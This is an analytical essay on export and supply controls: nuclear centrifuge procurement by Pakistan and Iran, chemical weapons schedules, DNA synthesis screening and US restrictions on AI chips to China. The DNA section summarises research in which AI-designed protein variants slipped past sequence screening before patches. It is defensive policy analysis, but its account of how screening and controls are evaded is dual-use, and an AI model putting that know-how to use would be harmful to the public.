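Western governments noticed the purchases in the late 1970s, and the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979. It resumed its support after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it wanted Pakistan's help. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Acton repeats the question "after detection—what?", which the American strategist Fred Iklé once asked about arms control.

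The stolen plans were less useful than they seemed. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it, and the plans were incomplete, inaccurate and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge, but dropped it for the stolen design. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple ones on their own. Both figures cover only the machine, and a working plant takes longer.

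Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Their programmes therefore used the same family of designs and many of the same parts, which made them a monoculture too. Intelligence agencies learned which orders to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, which the authorities intercepted.

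Exposing the network revealed parts of several countries' programmes at once. The agencies also used what they learned about the machines to sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. A state that develops its own design is harder to catch this way, though it has to solve more problems itself.

### Iran changes the material

Iran began buying from Khan's network in 1987 and kept its enrichment programme secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. One of the centrifuge designs it bought needed a specialised metal that few factories could make and suppliers restricted. Iranian engineers eventually redesigned the centrifuge to use a different material.

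Iran had recognised that its original centrifuge was poorly designed, but according to Montgomery it could not test the first machine based on a new design until 2009, 22 years after its first purchase. Iran spent only part of that time changing the material. It tested the new machines at a plant that IAEA inspectors were visiting, so intelligence agencies did not have to uncover them.

Iran had not escaped the controls completely, because suppliers restricted the replacement material too, but it had swapped one purchasing problem for another that it could handle better. To catch this kind of substitution, a defender has to list the likely replacements as well as the material in the original design, which can at least keep the second route difficult.

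### Kemp's twenty countries

Three cases are too few to show how most states would fare. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the project covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, among them Pakistan and Iran.

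He concluded that nearly every state could now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign assistance or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries had succeeded with very modest technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that thirteen of the twenty had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Both figures are about two-thirds of the sample.

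Kemp argues that gas centrifuges have become easier to build because ordinary industry has improved while the machine has stayed the same. Tools that were state of the art in the 1950s became common, and he thinks the technical barrier had largely gone by the end of the 1980s. He therefore wants policy to address why governments want nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the weapons less prestigious.

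He does not want to abolish controls. They still hinder more advanced centrifuges and routes that don't use centrifuges, and they add to the difficulties of a badly run programme, such as Libya's.

The study is strong evidence that many states can develop a centrifuge, but weaker evidence that controls don't matter, because several of the successful countries, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that the states that caused most concern (Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea) lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If the states that want weapons tend to be the less capable ones, controls may still slow them, even if two-thirds of the states in the study could ignore those controls.

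Pakistan's history partly supports Kemp's argument. Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge for one based on a stolen design, so its dependence on foreign parts was partly a choice. Tighter controls might have sent it back to the simpler centrifuge, which could have been the quicker route.

### Bad management and slow adoption

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues that poor management partly explains why so few of the states that could build nuclear weapons have done so. A nuclear programme needs scientists and engineers to work together for years and report failures honestly, and rulers who govern through personal favour and fear tend to undermine such work. Montgomery cites Hymans and others for the finding that personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

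This qualifies Kemp's conclusion. He also says that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. Kemp and Hymans disagree mainly about how common this problem is. Kemp expects it to hold back a small subset of future programmes, while Hymans thinks it explains much of the record so far.

Montgomery extends the argument to new technology. Acquiring a technology is only the first of his four stages. A state must then put it into production and fit it into the rest of its programme, while other countries try to contain the result. He cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and notes that they had limited success.

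In 2025 he expected 3D printing, artificial intelligence and remote sensing to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A printer might make some centrifuge parts, but its user would need considerable skill and special powders, some of which governments already control. AI could speed up the design of parts, but it could also help analysts find likely factories. Satellites reveal hidden sites, but governments also learn from them what to hide.

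The history supports Montgomery's scepticism about sudden change, but his claim that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a success for non-proliferation seems too strong. Pakistan's first weapons used uranium from its centrifuges, and he accepts that enrichment has probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal. The network may have slowed its customers, but he cannot observe what they would have done without it.

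### Why are there only nine?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) compare this with a Pentagon forecast from the same year of eight more, for a total of twelve. Nine states now have them. The Pentagon thought that cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread might hold states back. These factors have more to do with motives than with access to technology, and most of them fit Kemp's account.

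According to Acton's figures, mostly from the mid-2010s, about 110 states could make some of the dual-use components that nuclear facilities need, and 71 states and Taiwan had significant nuclear activities. Only 15 operated an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant or both. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least six of the 15 had none. A lack of technology cannot explain these states' restraint, because they already had plants that could make fissile material.

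For the others, several explanations fit some cases and fail in others.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it as the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply controls | Procurement problems slowed Pakistan and Iran | At least six states had sensitive plants but no weapons |
| Treaties | Nearly all NPT members without weapons have remained without them | Iraq ran a secret programme as a member |
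| Inspection | The IAEA found North Korea in breach in 1994, before it had tested a weapon | North Korea tested one anyway in 2006 |
| Alliances | Japan and West Germany did not go beyond exploring the idea | Britain and France built weapons as American allies |
| Lack of demand | Sweden and Switzerland explored the idea and stopped | Iraq and Libya wanted weapons and did not get them |

These explanations are hard to separate because most of them tend to apply to the same countries. A close American ally usually has good access to trade, belongs to the NPT, accepts inspections and has less need for its own weapons. Governments also choose whether to join a treaty, and those that don't want a bomb give up little by signing. A low rate of cheating among members would therefore not prove that membership restrained them.

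Jenkins credits the NPT with a great deal. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. That seems too generous, because North Korea also began violating the treaty before it left in 2003.

Controls and falling demand can also work together. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 5% chance each year of losing interest in its weapons programme. If controls lengthened the programme from two years to six, the chance that the government would abandon it before finishing would rise from about 10% to about 26%. In the additional cases, the government would give up because it lost interest, but without the delay it would have finished first, so a historian could reasonably name either as the main cause.

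The case histories support the conclusion that inability does not explain all of the restraint, and that controls have slowed determined states more often than they have stopped them. There is much less basis for saying whether treaties, alliances or weak demand did most to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Statistics are unlikely to settle that ranking because there have been so few serious weapons programmes.

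### Assessing a new process

A government that develops a new enrichment process may give others another way round supply controls. Laser enrichment has raised this question in the United States for years. An American programme to develop it ended in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2006 General Electric acquired the rights to another laser process from Silex Systems, an Australian company, and its nuclear business with Hitachi applied in 2009 to build a commercial plant.

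Acton lists the questions somebody should have asked. Would a profitable plant encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment? Could the company keep the details secret for decades? Would a secret laser plant be harder to detect than a centrifuge plant? And would Silex take the technology to another country if Washington refused a licence?

He does not think the answers were obvious, or that refusing the licence was clearly better than approving it. He objects that the government never made the assessment. The NRC said its only role in non-proliferation was to protect classified information, and it left the rest to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. The only analysis by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the applicant. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The NRC granted the licence in September 2012 and the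 following year rejected a petition to require such assessments in future.

The company never built that plant. According to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, the licence ended in 2021 during a change of ownership, and the new owners applied in 2025 to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The NRC's timetable includes an environmental statement, a safety evaluation due by January 2027 and a hearing, but no separate proliferation assessment. Nuclear News' *GLE and Silex announce final EIS for Paducah enrichment facility* reported in October 2026 that, according to the companies, the final environmental statement supported a licence.

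The long, expensive history of laser enrichment suggests that it is not an easy shortcut for other states. But a successful commercial plant would show everybody that the process works, even if its owners kept every design secret.

### What the strikes on Iran changed

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit the number and type of its centrifuges, its stocks of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement has since collapsed. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Export controls delayed and complicated its programme but did not stop it from producing this material.

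Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. They attacked nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had identified no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). The strikes had therefore put known plants out of action, at least temporarily, which supply controls had never done. Grossi's statement doesn't rule out work at sites the agency hasn't identified.

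Because of the attacks, the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. But the agency stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the new war, and later resumed them only at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026).

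In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The agency said in its report of 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors did not know where the 440 kilograms were, or whether they had survived the bombing. La Nouvelle Tribune gives the agency's estimate that this stock could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

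Inspectors have also never seen an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The plant's exact location remains unconfirmed, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

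Iran has long denied wanting a nuclear weapon, and an unverified stockpile does not prove otherwise. But the attacks may have given it a stronger reason to want one, and Kemp thought policy had neglected states' motives. If Iran still has the uranium, it has already done much of the enrichment that export controls were meant to block. It would need a smaller plant to finish, and Acton considered small centrifuge plants the hardest thing for inspectors to find, even when they had access to the country.

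## Do lists and screening hold against new chemical and biological designs?

A list of named items is easier to escape in chemistry and biology than in centrifuge engineering. Few materials suit a centrifuge, so suppliers could anticipate the one Iran's engineers switched to and restrict it too. But chemists can make new compounds much faster than governments can list them, and biologists can now design proteins that don't occur in nature. A government can instead prohibit a purpose, such as poisoning people, whatever the substance. It can also try to control anything with a harmful function, even if nobody has seen it before.

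| What the control names | Can officials apply it before any harm occurs? | Does a new design escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Yes, by checking a name or a formula | Yes, until somebody adds it to the list |
| Functions | Only if they can predict what the item does | Only if the prediction is wrong |
| Purposes | Only if they have evidence of intent | No |

### The chemical schedules and the general prohibition

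The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, lists specific chemicals but also restricts all toxic chemicals by purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and water companies buy it by the tonne, but it counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it to attack a town.

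The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or in making them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry produces in large quantities. Members must declare specified activities with these chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors.

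In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A chemist from the Soviet programme had revealed the programme's existence in 1992, but the Novichoks were still on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so they fell outside the inspectors' routine work. Using one as a weapon was nevertheless illegal because, as the Arms Control Association points out, the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not.

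The list took more than two years to catch up. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition on 16 October 2018. Russia called the proposal politically motivated and made one of its own. The OPCW's executive council approved the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but any member could force a vote by objecting within 90 days, and the matter went to the full conference. Chemistry World reported that the conference agreed on 27 November 2019 to add five families of compounds, the first additions since the treaty took effect. The change came into force on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

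This is slow for a danger that experts had known about for a quarter of a century. But the members listed families of compounds rather than single ones, so the new entries also cover relatives of the known agents that nobody has yet made. A slightly altered version of a listed agent may therefore still be on the list.

The list remains useful because a customs officer can compare the name on a shipping document with a schedule, but can't tell from a drum what its owner intends. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and each may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. "OPCW can now keep tabs on these chemicals," the toxicologist Alastair Hay said of the Novichoks after the vote, according to The Wire.

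Listing an agent also changes what an accuser has to prove. If inspectors find a secret workshop making an unlisted nerve agent, the country's government can claim a peaceful purpose and argue about the quantity. Once the agent is in Schedule 1, failing to declare the workshop is itself a breach.

None of this stops a government that is willing to lie, because routine inspections begin with what each member declares. The schedules mainly restrain companies, traders and governments that intend to comply. They also restrain small groups, which usually have to buy ingredients from suppliers who obey the rules. Against a state with its own chemists, defence depends mostly on intelligence agencies and on the general prohibition, which works only if other governments are prepared to enforce it.

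### Checking orders for DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans weapons by purpose, and covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production. But it has no schedules or inspectors, so in practice control depends more on national laws on dangerous organisms and checks by suppliers.

Laboratories used to copy most of their DNA from living things, but they can now send a company a text file of a sequence and receive the synthetic DNA by post. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a supplier checks an order. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common protocol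 is based on American government guidance.

A match does not end the matter, because vaccine researchers and hospitals have good reasons to order such sequences. The investigation of the customer therefore carries much of the weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses 3% of dangerous orders and that the staff wrongly clear one dishonest customer in ten. If they investigate only after a match, the share of dangerous orders that gets through is

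0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 ≈ 12.7%

The product rule would have given 0.3%. It doesn't apply because the second check happens only if the first flags the order, and an order that passes the second check can go ahead despite the flag. Perfect software would reduce the 12.7% only to 10%, whereas halving the staff's mistakes would reduce it to about 7.9%. Improving the software is worthwhile, but in this example it is better to invest in checking customers.

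The shared protocol and databases set a common minimum standard. A small supplier doesn't need its own experts on every pathogen, and it has less excuse for the careless screening that dishonest buyers look for. Researchers who discover a new danger can add it to a database that many companies use. But if a dangerous sequence is missing from a shared database, all of those companies may miss it.

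*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint. It is one for anyone whose plan depends on ordering it, but not in the strict sense, because dangerous organisms also exist in nature and in laboratory collections.

### Proteins that the software did not recognise

Screening by resemblance is limited because a new design may not resemble anything in the database. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, October 2025) tested this limit. All twelve researchers also worked on a follow-up paper, whose listed institutions include Microsoft; the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies; developers of screening software such as Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid; and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva.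 People who could repair the software therefore helped to look for the flaw.

According to heise online's *Study*, researchers used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested four screening systems on them. The AI changed the proteins' sequences while trying to preserve their shapes, on which their functions largely depend. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the variants.

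At first, the screening tools missed thousands of variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the team's own account of the project, reports that not all of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The developers then wrote and distributed patches, after which the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures had rated more likely to work like the originals.

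These two results are not directly comparable. The "thousands" figure counts every variant that screening missed, many of which might have been useless, while the 97% covers only the more plausible ones. The 97% is also an average across the tools, so a supplier's protection depends on which tool it uses.

The repair nevertheless shows an advantage of a common design. Because a few products served much of the industry, one group of experts could test them, tell the developers privately and have repairs ready before publication. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody must then pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them. A supplier that doesn't install them remains exposed, as the unpatched computers that Slammer infected were.

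The main uncertainty is whether the variants would have been dangerous, because a protein that looks right on a computer may not work in a test tube. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Their results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and differ enough to evade the repaired screening software.

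In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave the four repaired tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes. Of the remaining two, one missed too much and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. They concluded that even a determined adversary using today's widely available design tools would probably be caught.

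Wittmann and colleagues were much less confident about the future. All four screening tools depend on some resemblance between an order and a known danger, so the researchers expect them to become ineffective if AI becomes able to design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. The tools have different developers and currently make somewhat different mistakes, so a supplier that ran two of them would gain some protection but get more false alarms. Running two would not help against a design that resembles nothing known, because both would miss it.

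A screener that predicted what a sequence does would have a different weakness. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that such prediction is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that software can learn, and it proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case. But according to Wittmann and colleagues, no such screener was ready for use in July 2026, and they don't know whether prediction would work from only a small part of a sequence. In that case, they think a reliable judgement would probably need other evidence, including information about the customer.

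A rule that names functions depends on the available means of recognising them, and regulators ran into this difficulty in the autumn. The American DNA screening standard was due to shift from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

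### Who has to screen?

The United States replaced that standard on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that NIST, the American standards agency, has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

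It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. This deliberate monoculture is probably the right choice when one careless sale may be enough to cause a disaster, but it makes the quality of the list more important. NIST will also test suppliers and software with simulated attacks, which should find some errors. But the duties in the policy depend on available funding.

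Screeners must now report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. This makes it somewhat harder for a buyer to try ten careful companies in turn, because the first refusal may lead to an investigation.

The policy's largest omission is that companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals may still buy from any supplier. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks. The policy also leaves out synthesisers that laboratories already own. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in Science.

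Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate's version, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and also cover resellers and manufacturers of benchtop machines. It hopes a law will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, supports binding rules because suppliers that skip the checks can take business from those that screen.

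The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes new biosecurity safeguards. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that full negotiations on the main regulation had not begun. Because the Act is still a proposal, its safeguards do not yet apply to any supplier or machine in the Union. The British government published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

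American rules may still influence foreign companies, because any supplier needs certification to sell to federally funded laboratories. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that this could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but the rules give no incentive to foreign companies that sell only in their own countries, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

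Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets are ambitious for an industry that has mostly regulated itself, but meeting them would still leave up to a fifth of suppliers without full checks. Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public disclosures to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers those are. That uncertainty can deter a lone amateur who fears being reported, but it is a weaker obstacle to a state, which can set up a respectable laboratory as a customer or make its own DNA.

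### Defences that need not recognise the agent

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. According to the Hindustan Times, 22 people were infected and five died, 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at an army biodefence laboratory, although some scientists dispute this. If the FBI was right, screening DNA orders would not have prevented the attack, because the sender already had access to anthrax.

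Some defences work without anyone knowing what the agent is. Ventilation replaces contaminated air and filters clean it, whether the particles come from a listed virus, a new one or ordinary influenza. A well-fitted protective mask filters the air that one person breathes. None of these defences depends on a database, so evading screening does not help a design get past them. They also work against natural epidemics, which gives governments a reason to pay for them even if no attack happens.

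They are only partial barriers, but partial barriers can be enough to end an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, and that ventilation and masks each cut transmission by 20%. With either one alone, each person infects 1.2 others and the epidemic grows. With both, the figure is

1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96

and the epidemic shrinks. This assumes that both measures work equally well everywhere. Suppose instead that half of all infections happen in offices and half in homes, and that each measure cuts transmission in offices by 40% and does nothing in homes. Each still cuts the total by 20%, but together they leave 0.27 infections in offices and 0.75 in homes. The total is 1.02, and the epidemic keeps growing. As with the two scanners at the parcel depot, the second measure adds less when both are weak in the same places. A city with good ventilation in its offices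 would do better to concentrate on homes, buses and care homes.

Ventilation runs all the time and needs no warning, although it needs electricity. Masks help only if people have them and put them on. Trials that encouraged the public to wear masks have found modest and uncertain effects, partly because many participants didn't wear them consistently. Many countries also ran short of masks in early 2020, because they all tried to buy them at once and depended heavily on Chinese factories. A government that had already bought reusable masks would avoid this shared cause of shortages.

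Somebody also has to notice that an epidemic has begun. Ordinary laboratory tests look for a particular germ, so they can miss one that nobody expects. Broad sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample, for example from sewage or hospital patients, without choosing a target beforehand. It is less independent of DNA screening than it seems. A sewage sample contains an enormous number of harmless sequences, so software has to decide which ones deserve attention. If that software compares sequences with the same databases that DNA suppliers use, a new design could escape detection by both methods.

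Analysts can reduce this overlap by looking for any sequence that becomes more common each week, since an epidemic has to grow, whatever causes it. The method raises an alarm only after many people are infected, and it can't detect a chemical weapon. But it fails in different cases from a search for known dangers, so it complements screening better than a second database would.

According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that screening is necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Vaccines usually have to match the agent, so developers need to identify it first, but spare hospital beds and trained staff are useful against almost any agent.

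States can plan an attack with all of these defences in mind, as they can with screening. A government could choose an agent that spreads through food or water, against which masks and ventilation do little. Hospitals could still treat the victims, and the disease might spread to the government's own people. Individuals and small groups have much less choice of agent, so clean indoor air is a second barrier to them after screening by DNA suppliers.

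## Can a state build advanced AI without the controlled chips?

Advanced AI depends on far fewer suppliers than synthetic DNA does. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised processors. A few companies design these, and the American company Nvidia sells the most. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nvidia buys its HBM from three companies.

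Chipmakers use American tools and software at almost every stage of production, so the US government claims authority over many sales between foreign companies. It has used that authority mainly against China, which has the engineers, money and motive to look for a substitute.

### What the United States has restricted

The United States imposed its first sweeping limits on advanced chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later to cover them, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* recounts. The United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

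In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip two generations behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Officials had refused export licences for such chips by default until a January 2026 rule had them review each application individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers and that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

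The number of licences is a poor measure of how many chips arrived. Officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Yet in July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, including other chips of the same generation. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing restricts their import to encourage companies to use Chinese processors.

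Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump said the same week that he wanted China to get only "older chips", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

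### Smuggling and renting

A Chinese developer who can't buy Nvidia's best chips can do without them, which is substitution, or can smuggle them or rent computers that contain them, which is evasion. Better enforcement can reduce evasion, but it doesn't affect chips designed by Chinese companies and made in Chinese factories.

No outsider knows how widely the chip controls are evaded. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought smuggling charges against three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

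Renting the chips was simpler because it was not clearly illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that a company selling computing time needs no licence because it ships nothing to its customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Companies in Singapore could buy the chips without a licence, and Chinese developers could train models on them from China.

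In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832 and the limit is about 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies.

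A limit of 750 chips restricts scale more than access. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in its 2024 technical report on V3 that the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At the same efficiency, 750 chips would do the work in about five months. A company could also rent below the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would be fine for answering users' questions but awkward for training one large model, since training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. The rule also counts centres together if they share a workload.

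The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### How much Huawei can make

The leading Chinese substitute is Huawei's Ascend family of processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates Huawei's 2026 production from the company's memory supplies. It compares different chips by converting them into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

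| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of the main chip, in quadrillions of four-bit operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |
| Chips in the largest tightly linked system already shipping | 384 | 72 |

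Huawei's computing output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4% for 2026, assuming a more generous two million chips, and expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027. These figures compare peak speeds. Huawei probably does worse in practice, because its software is less mature and leaves more of the hardware idle.

Some of the 1.5 million chips are not strictly substitutes, because they contain foreign parts. Epoch AI thinks about 430,000 of them use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. Only the other 990,000 or so, about two-thirds of this year's chips, could have been made with Chinese memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling estimate is highly speculative, because it inferred the shipments from unusual jumps in two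 distributors' revenue. Huawei also bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024.

Most of those 990,000 use no HBM. Huawei built one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory that Chinese factories already produce in quantity, much as Iran's engineers redesigned a centrifuge for a material they could get. The slower memory is adequate for reading a user's question, which takes a lot of calculation, but it seriously slows writing the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model from memory again and again.

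Memory is the main constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, could produce tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it made nothing else. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each Ascend contains two. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would remain around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

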